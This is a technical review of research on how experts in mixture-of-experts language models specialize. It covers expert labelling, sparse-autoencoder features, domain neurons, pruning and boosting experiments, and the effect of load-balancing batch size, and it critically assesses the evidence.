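The expert that closes brackets receives a nearly average mix of tokens, but its output strongly favours a few closing symbols. The role-playing expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", and promotes game terms that might come next. Counting the types of token routed to each expert could miss both. The expert for names shows the opposite pattern, receiving a distinctive set of tokens but promoting a varied one.

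Across OLMoE's late layers, the output score was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. The team concluded that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than represent broad subjects. But splitting a cluster cannot lower the divergence this score measures, so finer clusters would tend to give higher scores for any expert.

The ten large clusters don't correspond to subjects either. The team's one example of these consists of word stems, including "analys", "correl" and "walked". In their examples, recognizable subjects such as economics and computing appear only when there are 1,000 clusters. An economics expert could therefore have the same pattern of scores as an expert with a narrow grammatical task.

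### Testing the labels

To test whether labelled experts affect the output, the team picked ten at random from each of three OLMoE layers. Gemini then wrote 20 test cases for each expert, using only the expert's label. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. For the role-playing expert, one case was "The boss has a high resistance to physical", with "damage" as the target.

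They then calculated how much each expert's output directly raised the target's score. This works because every component adds its output to the same hidden state, so the final score is approximately a sum of contributions. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest. It was inactive 80% of the time on control cases written for other experts.

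OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so being among the eight largest contributors means little more than being active. Under even routing, an expert would be inactive for 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% figure for the control cases doesn't show unusual selectivity. The evidence for selectivity is the contrast with the matched cases, where the expert was consistently active. The labels can therefore predict some new situations in which the router picks an expert.

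The team calls this causal evidence, but they only calculated an expert's direct contribution. They never removed an expert or changed its output, and they did not check whether other experts would have supplied the same word without it.

The label and its score also both come from only 40 snippets at the extreme, out of about 62,500. That is one in 1,600, while an average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, so a good score is weak evidence of what the expert does with most of its tokens.

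In one of the team's own failure cases, an OLMoE expert received a label about completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 snippets. The other nine included the starts of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. The label fitted only 30% of the expert's test snippets.

Some labels are too vague to distinguish one expert from another. In an early layer of ERNIE, for example, many labels describe word fragments in names and technical terms. Other labels combine things with no obvious connection. One ERNIE expert responds to "for" and to digits in mathematical expressions, and another responds to parts of species names and to the word "created" in Wikipedia metadata.

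### Many unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that such mixtures are normal. Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several of these "micro-domains". Under their superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are mostly unrelated, rather than parts of one broader subject, as anatomy, diseases and surgery are parts of medicine.

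They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Related topics often occur together, so an expert that handled all of them would have to keep several similar signals apart at once. Bruises and diodes rarely occur together, so an expert can handle both with little confusion. Load balancing within small batches may also contribute, since it spreads the few subjects in a batch over all the experts. This reason is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens can cover many subjects, unless the load-balancing loss is computed over smaller parts of a batch.

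To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues needed a way to identify micro-domains, and they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{Top}_s\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

$\text{Top}_s$ keeps the $s$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, because each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as words for injuries. The dictionaries for OLMoE had 32,768 features, with 32 active for each token, and those for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072.

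These features predict routing well. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers using them reached a macro-F1 of 0.730, compared with 0.296 from token type alone. The classifiers did worse in one later layer, where the autoencoder also reconstructed the hidden state least accurately.

The next step was to find the features that lead the router to choose each expert. For expert $i$, let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, which is the score it has to beat. The margin is $m_i = r_i - \tau_i$, and the contribution of feature $f$ to it is approximately

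$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction in the dictionary. The team averaged the positive contributions over tokens that went to the expert and subtracted the average over tokens that did not. They gave each feature to the expert for which this difference was largest and kept each expert's top 20.

A language model then described every feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served one domain, Lasy and colleagues reasoned, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. The average was 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Features drawn at random from 50 clusters of equal size would occupy

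$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. They conclude that an expert's features have something in common but still span many unrelated topics.

A domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so a medical expert need not score 1. The chance figure of 16.6 is also too high if some clusters are larger than others. For example, if ten large clusters each contained 8% of the features and 40 small ones each contained 0.5%, twenty features drawn at random would occupy about 11.9 clusters, not much more than the observed numbers. An expert's features may therefore have less in common than the comparison with 16.6 suggests, which would strengthen the hypothesis.

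### Does the selection of features affect the count?

Assigning each feature to only one expert could raise the count. OLMoE uses eight experts for each token, so the same feature can help to select several of them. Suppose eight experts all specialize in medicine and the dictionary has 80 medical features that help to select all eight. If experts could share features, each one's top 20 could be entirely medical. If each feature can go to only one expert, each expert gets about ten medical features and fills its other ten places with non-medical ones, which raises the count even though the experts are the same.

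With 400 medical features, each expert would get about 50 and the rule would make no difference. The dictionaries are large, with 512 features per expert in OLMoE and 4,096 in gpt-oss-20b, so the effect may be small. The rule could also lower the count by removing general features that many experts share. Repeating the count with shared features included would show how much the rule changes it.

The count also weights all 20 features equally. If one medical feature accounted for most of an expert's use and 19 weak features for the rest, the expert would still seem highly diverse.

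As further support, Lasy and colleagues report that a classifier predicts routing better when it can use more features per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, macro-F1 rose from 0.280 with one feature per token to 0.789 with 128. But a single word in a medical text can have features for its topic, its grammatical role and its spelling, and routing can depend on all of these even if the expert serves only one domain.

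Descriptions of individual experts are more direct evidence. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries, to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes and resistors. Another responds to instructions in C code and to herbs and spices.

### How well do the explanations predict routing?

Lasy and colleagues used a language model to turn each expert's top 45 features into a written explanation. They gave the model examples in which a feature was active, some where the expert was chosen and some where it was not. A second model then used the explanation to judge 100 new passages per expert, 15 of which contained a token routed to that expert.

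| Explanation based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Snippets with the largest outputs, as in *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

These F1 scores cannot be compared directly with the 0.8 in the earlier study, because answering "yes" every time scores only 0.26 when 15% of the passages are positive. The earlier test also took its positive examples from the most extreme snippets, and its judge accepted looser matches.

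For 19% of OLMoE's experts, explanations based on the largest outputs were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this method is meant to explain where an expert has a large effect, not every case where the router selects it.

Even the best explanations leave a lot out. On gpt-oss-20b, their precision averaged 0.47 and their recall 0.64. In a set of 100 passages with 15 positives, an explanation with those scores would flag about 20 passages, about ten of them correctly, and miss about five positives. Two people who judged 150 examples agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model's judgements 86% of the time, so an unreliable judge is probably not the main reason for the low scores.

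### Domain-specific sets of neurons

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* starts from domains and asks which neurons matter for each. An expert's output is a sum over its neurons. Neuron $j$ adds its value $a_j$ times its column $w_j$ of the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled by the routing weight $p$. The neuron's importance for a body of text $D$ combines the sizes of these contributions over all tokens $t$:

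$$I_j(D) = \|w_j\| \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(p(t)\,a_j(t)\big)^2}$$

When the router does not choose the expert, $p(t)$ is zero. A neuron can therefore be important because it responds strongly or because its expert processes many of the tokens.

The team used nine groups of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions, plus code. In each layer of six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons most important for each group. They repeated the selection on separate documents from the same group and measured how many neurons the two sets shared. The overlap was 58 to 74% within a group and 15 to 24% between groups, compared with about 6% expected for random sets.

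Both samples in a group came from the same collections, such as sets of school mathematics problems, so the higher figure partly reflects similar sources and formats. Format clearly matters, since ordinary and multiple-choice text in the same category shared only 27 to 44% of their neurons, averaged over several selection sizes.

Subject seems to matter as well. In five of the six models, the two medical groups overlapped more than any other pair, at 41 to 52%, although both include material from the same collection of biomedical questions. Among groups with the same format, overlap within a group was still at least 40 percentage points higher than overlap between groups.

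Part of the overlap within a group could arise simply because both samples use the same experts. If sets $A$ and $B$ each contain $n$ neurons, of which $A_e$ and $B_e$ are in expert $e$, and each expert has $N_e$ neurons, choosing neurons at random within each expert would give an expected overlap of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_e \frac{A_e\,B_e}{N_e}$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this baseline predicts an overlap of 38%, but the actual overlap was 66%. The average overlap in each model exceeded the baseline by between 22 and 40 percentage points. The two samples therefore overlap in which neurons matter inside an expert, as well as in which experts matter.

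### Holding the tokens fixed

Vocabulary can make a neuron, like an expert, look specialized in a domain. To control for this, the team recalculated importance using only the few token types that occurred in all nine groups.

| Model | Within a group, all tokens | Between groups, all tokens | Within a group, shared token types | Between groups, shared token types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |
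| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 73% | 30% |

Overlap between groups rose in every model and doubled in OLMoE, so vocabulary accounts for some of the difference between domains. But overlap within groups also rose, and the gap between the two stayed at 74 to 91% of its original size across the six models. The same token type therefore uses different neurons depending on the text around it.

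Token types that occur in every kind of text are probably punctuation and very common words, so the test provides little evidence about technical terms. It also doesn't control for format. The text around a comma in a list of answer options differs from the text around a comma in an essay, even if the list and the essay are both about medicine.

### Are domain neurons concentrated in a few experts?

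About 28 to 40% of the neurons selected for a group were selected for no other group. To find out where these exclusive neurons are, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* divides a group's share of the exclusive neurons in an expert by the group's share of those in the whole layer. If mathematics accounts for 30% of the exclusive neurons in one expert but 10% of those in the layer, the ratio for that expert is 3. The paper calls an expert enriched for a group when the ratio is above 1 by more than chance would explain.

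On average, 13 to 23% of the experts were enriched for a given group, and they contained 66 to 83% of its exclusive neurons. Some of this concentration follows from the definition, because enriched experts are those with more than their share of these neurons. A check on separate documents is more convincing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts enriched for a group accounted for 40% of the routing choices for its text and 14% for other text. The difference was much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 27% and 23%.

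The importance score also depends on routing, so it is partly linked to routing preference by construction. When the team adjusted for the number of tokens each expert processed, the typical correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model. Overlap within groups still exceeded overlap between groups by at least 27 percentage points. How often the router picks each expert therefore doesn't fully explain the domain differences in the neurons, but those neurons are less closely tied to particular experts than they first appear.

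The importance score measures the size of a contribution but not its effect on the answer, so the team tested that effect by removing the top 10% of neurons for each group. In 94 of 96 comparisons, this hurt performance on a matching task more than removing the same number of neurons at random, and scores in code and mathematics fell to near zero. The models therefore need these neurons for those tasks, but the team did not test whether removing them also damaged other abilities.

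### How far the accounts fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens each study examines. *The Expert Strikes Back* labels experts by the rare snippets in which their output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues tried to explain every routing choice. An expert could produce large outputs for one task and smaller outputs for many others.

On OLMoE, where both methods have been tried, the one-sentence labels predicted routing hardly better than answering "yes" every time. The single-task account therefore doesn't describe when the router selects an expert, but it could still describe where an expert has its greatest effect. Testing this would require measuring the share of an expert's total output that comes from its main task.

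An expert can be mixed even when its neurons are clean, because different neurons can do different jobs. One neuron might respond to injuries and another to diodes. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that individual experts are polysemantic, while paths through several layers are much narrower.

Lasy and colleagues' explanation is harder to reconcile with monosemantic neurons. If unrelated topics go to the same expert because they can use the same neurons without interfering, some of those neurons should be polysemantic. The probing experiments could easily have missed this because they compared tokens within one kind of text, so they would not have tested a neuron on both injuries and diodes.

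*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* finds that the neurons exclusive to mathematics or medicine are concentrated in a minority of experts, though each expert still contains neurons for several domains. If the router grouped micro-domains without regard to subject, these neurons should be spread fairly evenly. The concentration is better evidence of partial grouping by subject than the cluster counts, which depend on an uncertain estimate of what chance would produce. However, the groups of text also differ in format and language, so subject may not account for all of the concentration.

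The most important open question is whether an expert performs the same operation on its unrelated inputs, a possibility Lasy and colleagues raise. Injuries and electronic components have little in common as topics, but the expert might do the same thing with both, such as completing a technical noun. It would then have a single task despite its mixed inputs. Comparing the expert's outputs for tokens with different features would help to decide, since similar outputs would favour a single operation over several separate ones.

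## What happens when experts are removed or boosted?

Routing counts and neuron scores show which parts of a model are active on a subject, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model needs those parts. Deleting the experts most active on a subject tests whether they are necessary for it, and deleting all the others tests whether they are sufficient. Most research has tested sufficiency, because a model with fewer experts needs less memory.

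### Keeping only a domain's experts

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, introduced a method called EASY-EP. It starts with 25 questions from a domain and the model's own answers to them. They run this text through the model once and give each expert in a layer a score:

$$I_i = \sum_t p_i(t)\,\|E_i(x_t)\|\,\big(1 - \cos(x_t, \tilde{x}_t)\big)$$

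Here $p_i(t)$ is the expert's routing weight for token $t$ (zero if the router did not choose that expert) and $\|E_i(x_t)\|$ is the length of the expert's output. The last factor compares the hidden state before and after the experts' outputs are added. It is close to zero for tokens whose hidden state hardly changes, so those tokens contribute little.

This pruning method keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deletes the rest, along with their rows in the router's matrix, without retraining the model. The router still sends each token to eight experts, now the top eight of those left. The attention layers and shared experts also stay, so the test can only show that a set of experts is sufficient in combination with them.

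DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts per layer. With all of them, it averaged 67.2% on eight tests covering six domains. It averaged 66.6% with the best 128 for each domain, but only 17.4% with a random 128. With the best 64, the average was 45.2%, but the size of the drop varied greatly by domain. The score fell only from 77.1% to 72.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, but from 92.7% to 26.6% on medical licensing questions.

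Dong and colleagues also tested the half-size models outside their own domains. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Experts kept | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Medical licensing | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 40.5% |
| Best 128 for mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 3.5% |
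| Best 128 for code | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% | 16.0% |
| Best 128 for science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 4.2% |

Each half did well on its own domain and worse on others, though the losses were smaller in some related domains. The kind of text used to rank experts matters as well as its subject. Ranking them on pretraining-style mathematical text, instead of on problems with the model's answers, gave an AIME score of only 29.3%. The experts that suffice for solving competition problems are evidently not the ones that rank highest on mathematical text in general.

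Jha (2026) ran a similar test on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, in *Half the Experts, All the Code*. The text used to rank experts was 70% code and 30% general text. HumanEval+ has 164 short Python problems and MBPP+ has 378, and both are scored by running the model's code.

| Model | Experts kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
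| Qwen3.6 | All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | Best half | 89.6% | 72.8% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | Best quarter | 78.7% | 65.9% | 30.9 |
| Gemma 4 | All | 92.7% | 74.9% | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4 | Best half | 89.0% | 74.1% | 91.9 |

Of the changes at half size, only Qwen3.6's loss on MBPP+ was statistically significant. With a random half of their experts kept, Qwen3.6 averaged 27% on HumanEval+ and Gemma averaged 14%.

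The best way to rank experts differed between the models. On Qwen3.6 it was the average size of an expert's weighted output, a method called REAP, while on Gemma it was the total routing weight. When REAP chose which half of Gemma's experts to keep, the model scored only 76.2% on HumanEval+. Jha compared five rankings on the same problems that appear in the table, so the best results are probably slightly too high.

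Jha measured damage outside coding only by perplexity on general chat, and perplexity can be misleading. In Jha's own results, one random half of Qwen3.6 had a lower perplexity on code than the full model (4.82 compared with 5.38) but solved only 31% of the HumanEval+ problems. Perplexity scores each prediction with the correct preceding text in place, so it misses errors that build up as a model writes. The higher perplexity on chat suggests that the pruned models lost other abilities, but it doesn't show how much they lost.

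*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* describes a method that ranks neurons by the size of their contributions and deletes individual neurons rather than whole experts. The method keeps a single set of neurons for eleven domains, so it does not test whether one domain's neurons suffice for that domain. With 75% of the neurons left, six models kept between 91% and 98% of their original performance on average. With half left, they kept between 61% and 88%.

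Two comparisons of neuron pruning with REAP, which prunes whole experts, gave opposite results. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 74.7% before pruning, at most 71.9% with 75% of its neurons kept, and 69.0% with 75% of its experts kept. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 78.5% before pruning, at most 52.7% with half its neurons kept, and 60.8% with half its experts kept. The methods used different text to rank what to keep, so these comparisons don't cleanly test whether it is better to prune neurons or experts.

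Qwen3's performance depended heavily on the text used to choose which neurons to keep. With half its neurons, chosen using all eleven domains, it solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, compared with 87.2% for the full model. Choosing them using only the five domains with written answers raised the score to 63.4%, but lowered performance on multiple-choice tasks from about 91% of the original level to 80%. The selection can therefore sacrifice performance on an answer format as well as on a subject.

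### Why half can go but a small set fails

If a model can still do mathematics with half its experts removed, the removed experts may have served other subjects, which would be modularity. Or the experts may be redundant, meaning the model hardly needs the removed ones for any subject, because others can do the same work or because the removed ones contribute little. The mathematics score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

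For comparison, Dong and colleagues averaged each expert's scores over all six domains and kept the same half of the experts for every domain.

| Model | All experts | Best half for each domain | One half for all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.2% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.9% |

In DeepSeek-V3-0324, keeping a different half of the experts for each domain had no advantage on average over keeping the same half for all six. Most of the pruning was harmless because none of the six domains needed the deleted experts, not because those experts specialized in a different one of the six. They may still matter for something untested, such as fiction or other languages. In DeepSeek-R1, choosing experts separately for each domain improved scores by about five percentage points, but roughly half of that gain came from a single finance test.

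One half of the experts can serve every domain, even though the half chosen for code does very badly at mathematics. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a layer has 256 experts. Every subject needs 70 of them, six subjects have nine specialists each, and the other 132 contribute little. Half the layer is 128 experts, which is enough to include the 70 shared experts and all 54 specialists, but a half chosen for code may leave out the mathematics specialists.

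- The best half for code holds the 70 general experts, the nine for code and 49 others. It works for code but may lack most of the specialists for mathematics.
- One half for all six subjects has room for the general experts and all the specialists, 124 in total.
- The best quarter has 64 places, too few even for the general experts.
- A random half loses about 35 of the general experts, which harms every subject.

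Real experts do not fall into such neat groups, but Jha obtained direct evidence that general experts matter. One of the five rankings ordered experts by the ratio of their contribution to code to their contribution to general text. With only the top half of its experts by this ranking, Qwen3.6 solved 20.1% of HumanEval+, fewer than with a random half. Experts that contribute heavily to everything have a ratio near 1, so this ranking discards them, although code also depends on them. The same ranking did less damage to Gemma, which scored 64.0%.

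This explains why "sufficiency" is a misleading name for what pruning usually shows. Most of the experts in the half that suffices for code are not code experts. The same explanation fits Wang, Bhagia and Min's finding that an ordinary model lost about ten points when only a quarter of its experts were left.

Jha also looked for a link between particular deleted experts and particular failures. Jha ran the full Qwen3.6 model over its own solutions again and measured the share of routing weight that went to experts missing from the quarter-size model. This share averaged between 49% and 60%. It was only 1.0 percentage point higher for problems that the smaller model failed than for those it solved (95% confidence interval -0.7 to 2.6). If each failure came from losing an expert that the problem needed, we would expect a larger difference. Jha concludes that deep pruning causes a diffuse loss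 of capacity.

The amount of routing weight lost is a poor guide to the damage. Deleting a random half of the experts should also remove about 50% of the routing weight, yet the model solved 31% of HumanEval+ with the random half and 79% with the chosen quarter. The chosen quarter kept the experts with the largest outputs, which seems to matter more.

Some of the loss could also be recovered without restoring the deleted experts. Jha trained the quarter-size model briefly on the full model's answers, changing the attention layers, the shared expert and the routers but none of the remaining routed experts. Its HumanEval+ score rose from 78.7% to 84.1%, and its perplexity on general chat fell from 30.9 to 9.4. The improvement in perplexity may be overstated, because the training answers resembled the text used to measure it. Still, some of the lost ability probably depended on how the model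 used its experts, rather than on information stored only in the deleted ones.

It is hard to tell whether an expert is redundant without adding or removing it, because experts with similar outputs can each improve the model's predictions. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that experts chosen for the same token produce outputs in largely overlapping directions. Yet with the routing held fixed, adding the lower-ranked experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

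In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai and colleagues tested how redundant experts were by blocking some of those with the highest router scores for each token and making the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more in their model than in one with fewer, larger experts that had the same loss before the blocking. They took this as a sign that small experts are harder to replace. The test measured loss on mixed text, so it shows that the top experts matter for the tokens they process, but not that they matter for a particular domain.

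### Removing a domain's own experts

To test directly whether specialized experts are necessary, Dong and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts by total routing weight in each of three domains: mathematics, science and code. They then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for only one domain.

| Experts removed | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
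| Mathematics only | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Science only | 79.3% | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Code only | 78.7% | 71.7% | 55.7% |

Removing each domain's experts did the most damage in that domain and little elsewhere, as we would expect if those experts were necessary for it. This is some of the best evidence for domain experts in an ordinary model. However, the losses were only partial. The model still solved about two thirds of the AIME problems without its mathematics experts, whereas removing the "where" expert from Jacobs and Jordan's system would have ruined performance on the "where" task.

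Dong and colleagues do not report how many experts they removed, and they did not remove the same number at random for comparison. They also kept every expert that ranked in the top half for another of the three domains, which makes small losses in the other domains more likely. The loss on AIME is about three problems out of 30. The loss on GPQA Diamond, about 23 questions out of 198, is stronger evidence, but the team identified the science experts using GPQA's main set, which includes the Diamond questions.

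The result also depends on how the experts are ranked. When the team repeated the test with the EASY-EP score, removing the code experts lowered the LiveCodeBench score only from 63.3% to 62.3%. Removing the science experts still lowered the GPQA Diamond score by more than 12 points. The team suggests that this ranking produces more overlap between domains, which leaves fewer experts to remove.

Only the Arabic family of experts passed the stricter test that Salomone and colleagues ran on Command A+. The two studies used different models and different ways of choosing experts, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that specialized experts are partly necessary, to a degree that varies between domains.

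Removing selected neurons causes much greater damage than removing experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, it reduced code and mathematics scores to near zero, whereas removing the same number of neurons at random lowered scores by at most 15.9 points.

A HumanEval score near zero does not show that the removed neurons are specific to code, because the ability to write working programs is easily disrupted. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing a random 25% of the neurons also reduced the HumanEval score to less than 1%. The domain sets included neurons that other domains share. Removing neurons needed for nearly all writing would also bring the score near zero, so scores from other domains are needed to tell the two cases apart.

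Removing the neurons most important for ordinary Chinese text lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test, from 84.4% to 76.8%. Removing instead the neurons most important for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37.4%, so much of this second set's contribution was specific to the format or to the knowledge that such questions test. In three other models, including OLMoE, removing either set lowered accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing.

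### Boosting experts

If an expert holds mathematical ability, giving it more influence might improve a model's mathematics. Boosting multiplies the expert's routing weight or router score by a fixed number. Since models usually renormalize the weights, boosting one expert also weakens the others. For example, if four experts each have a weight of 0.25, tripling one raises its share to 0.50 and lowers the others to about 0.17 each.

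*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* reports such a test on ten models. For each one, the team looked for an expert that was often active on mathematics questions and preferred their most important tokens:

$$g(E_i) = P(E_i \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{important} \mid E_i) - P(\text{common} \mid E_i)\big]$$

The first factor is how often the expert is active in domain $D$, and the bracket compares the shares of important and common tokens among those the expert processes. The team tripled the weight of the single highest-scoring expert and tested the model on 10% of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

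The sample was about 135 questions, so if these are percentage points, the smallest gain is about four questions. Ten improvements out of ten are still unlikely to be luck. If boosting had no effect and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, the chance of all ten improving would be about 1 in 1,000.

But the team did not boost a random expert, or one selected for a different subject, to see whether mathematics improved just as much. They also did not check whether boosting the mathematics expert harmed other subjects. Their tests on "non-target" domains used mathematics and science questions from other benchmarks. Without these controls, the result shows that changing one expert's weight can improve a model's answers, but not that the expert specializes in mathematics.

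Other results suggest that boosting may have fixed a more general problem. In a larger test with several boosted experts, gpt-oss-120b's chemistry score rose from 50.2% to 79.2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and an earlier method that boosts experts associated with reasoning raised it to 78.0%. Three different interventions are unlikely to have added nearly the same amount of chemistry knowledge. Perhaps the unmodified model often failed to finish its answers. In one of the team's examples, the original gpt-oss-20b gets stuck in a long series of numerical guesses, while the boosted version reaches an answer.

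The biology results for gpt-oss-20b raise further doubts. Multiplying the weights of 20 selected experts by five raised the model's score from 76.4% to 78.7%. Cutting the same experts' weights to a tenth also raised it slightly, to 77.0%, so the model did not seem to need their full contribution. Boosting only the top five or ten experts lowered the score to about 73%. If these were biology experts, boosting the strongest of them should have helped. The team seems to have picked the best settings using the benchmark itself, which makes a two-point gain unconvincing. The largest gain in biology, 36.8 points on GPQA Diamond, comes from seven questions out of 19.

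*What Gets Activated* compares domain experts with "driver" experts, which have a large effect on the output whether or not they prefer a domain. To find them, the team changed an expert's router score slightly and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original distribution $P$ to a new one $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the predictions stay the same. The chosen experts' scores were then multiplied by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 in Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. On tests of sentiment, general knowledge and school mathematics, boosting domain experts raised test scores by an average of 2.08%, and boosting driver experts raised them by an average of 3.00%. Weakening either kind lowered test scores.

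Again, the experiment included no comparison with random experts or experts from another domain. Multiplying a score is also an unreliable way to boost an expert, because it makes a negative score more negative. One set of results may also be wrong, because boosting domain experts and boosting driver experts gave identical mathematics scores to four decimal places in all three models. If the two groups contained the same experts, weakening them should also have given identical scores, but it did not.

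Weakening the domain experts, whose selection by the router was most specific to mathematics, lowered mathematics scores by 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points, while weakening the driver experts lowered them by 4.9 to 8.8. If these results are reliable, they are evidence against using an expert's selectivity to measure its importance.

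## Can training make experts specialize by domain, and at what cost?

In ordinary models, a domain's experts are only partly necessary for it, and a small set of them is rarely sufficient. This results from how the models are trained, which developers can change. Even the amount of text the load-balancing loss covers at once affects how much experts specialize. Some researchers have gone further and trained experts to serve particular domains. They either choose the domains or design the training so that domains tend to form.

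### Balancing over a few texts or many

Each training step processes a large batch of text. Developers divide the batch among many processors, each of which works on a micro-batch of perhaps a few sequences, each several thousand tokens long. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open training software computes the load-balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averages the results. Leaving out the coefficient $\alpha$, the loss is

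$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\,j}\,P_i^{\,j}$$

where $M$ is the number of micro-batches, $f_i^{\,j}$ is the fraction of tokens in micro-batch $j$ that go to expert $i$, and $P_i^{\,j}$ is that expert's average probability there. Since a micro-batch often contains text from a single domain, this loss pushes the router to spread one program or one legal document over all the experts.

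Suppose a layer has two experts, each token uses one of them, and the batch consists of one micro-batch of code and one of law. A fully specialized router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the law to expert 2, with probability 1. Each micro-batch then uses only one expert, so the loss is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2, the same as if the router sent every token in the batch to one expert. A router that ignores the domain and splits each micro-batch evenly between the experts has a loss of 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, the value for perfect balance.

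Qiu and colleagues instead use each expert's share of the whole batch:

$$L_{\text{global}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\,\bar P_i$$

The bars denote averages over all the micro-batches. Each expert now handles half the tokens under either router, so both routers get a loss of 1. The loss no longer penalizes specialization, but it doesn't reward it. The processors need to exchange only one count per expert, and if they work through a batch in several rounds, a running total of the counts is a good approximation.

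The method has depended on the batch from the start. Shazeer and colleagues penalized the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the experts' loads, and they also computed this penalty for each batch.

### What the larger batch changes

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with small and large balancing batches. The table shows the models' scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

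| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 49.0% | 21.3% | 7.347 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 49.8% | 25.4% | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 60.0% | 48.1% | 5.778 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 60.8% | 54.3% | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 55.0% | 42.1% | 5.862 |
| 43 billion | 128, with running totals | 57.3% | 46.3% | 5.779 |

The larger balancing batch improved all three measures at every size, and mathematics gained the most.

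Estimating each expert's load over a larger batch helps because the text is more varied, not because more tokens make the estimate less noisy. To test this, the team estimated the load from a random sample of tokens drawn from the whole batch but no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and clearly better than with ordinary micro-batches (8.167). Weakening the micro-batch loss helped much less, lowering perplexity only to 8.154 at the best weight they tried.

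Balancing over the whole batch also made the experts more specialized. With micro-batch balancing, the model used its experts about equally for literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 for code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 for mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently selected experts, which hardly overlapped with those selected most for code.

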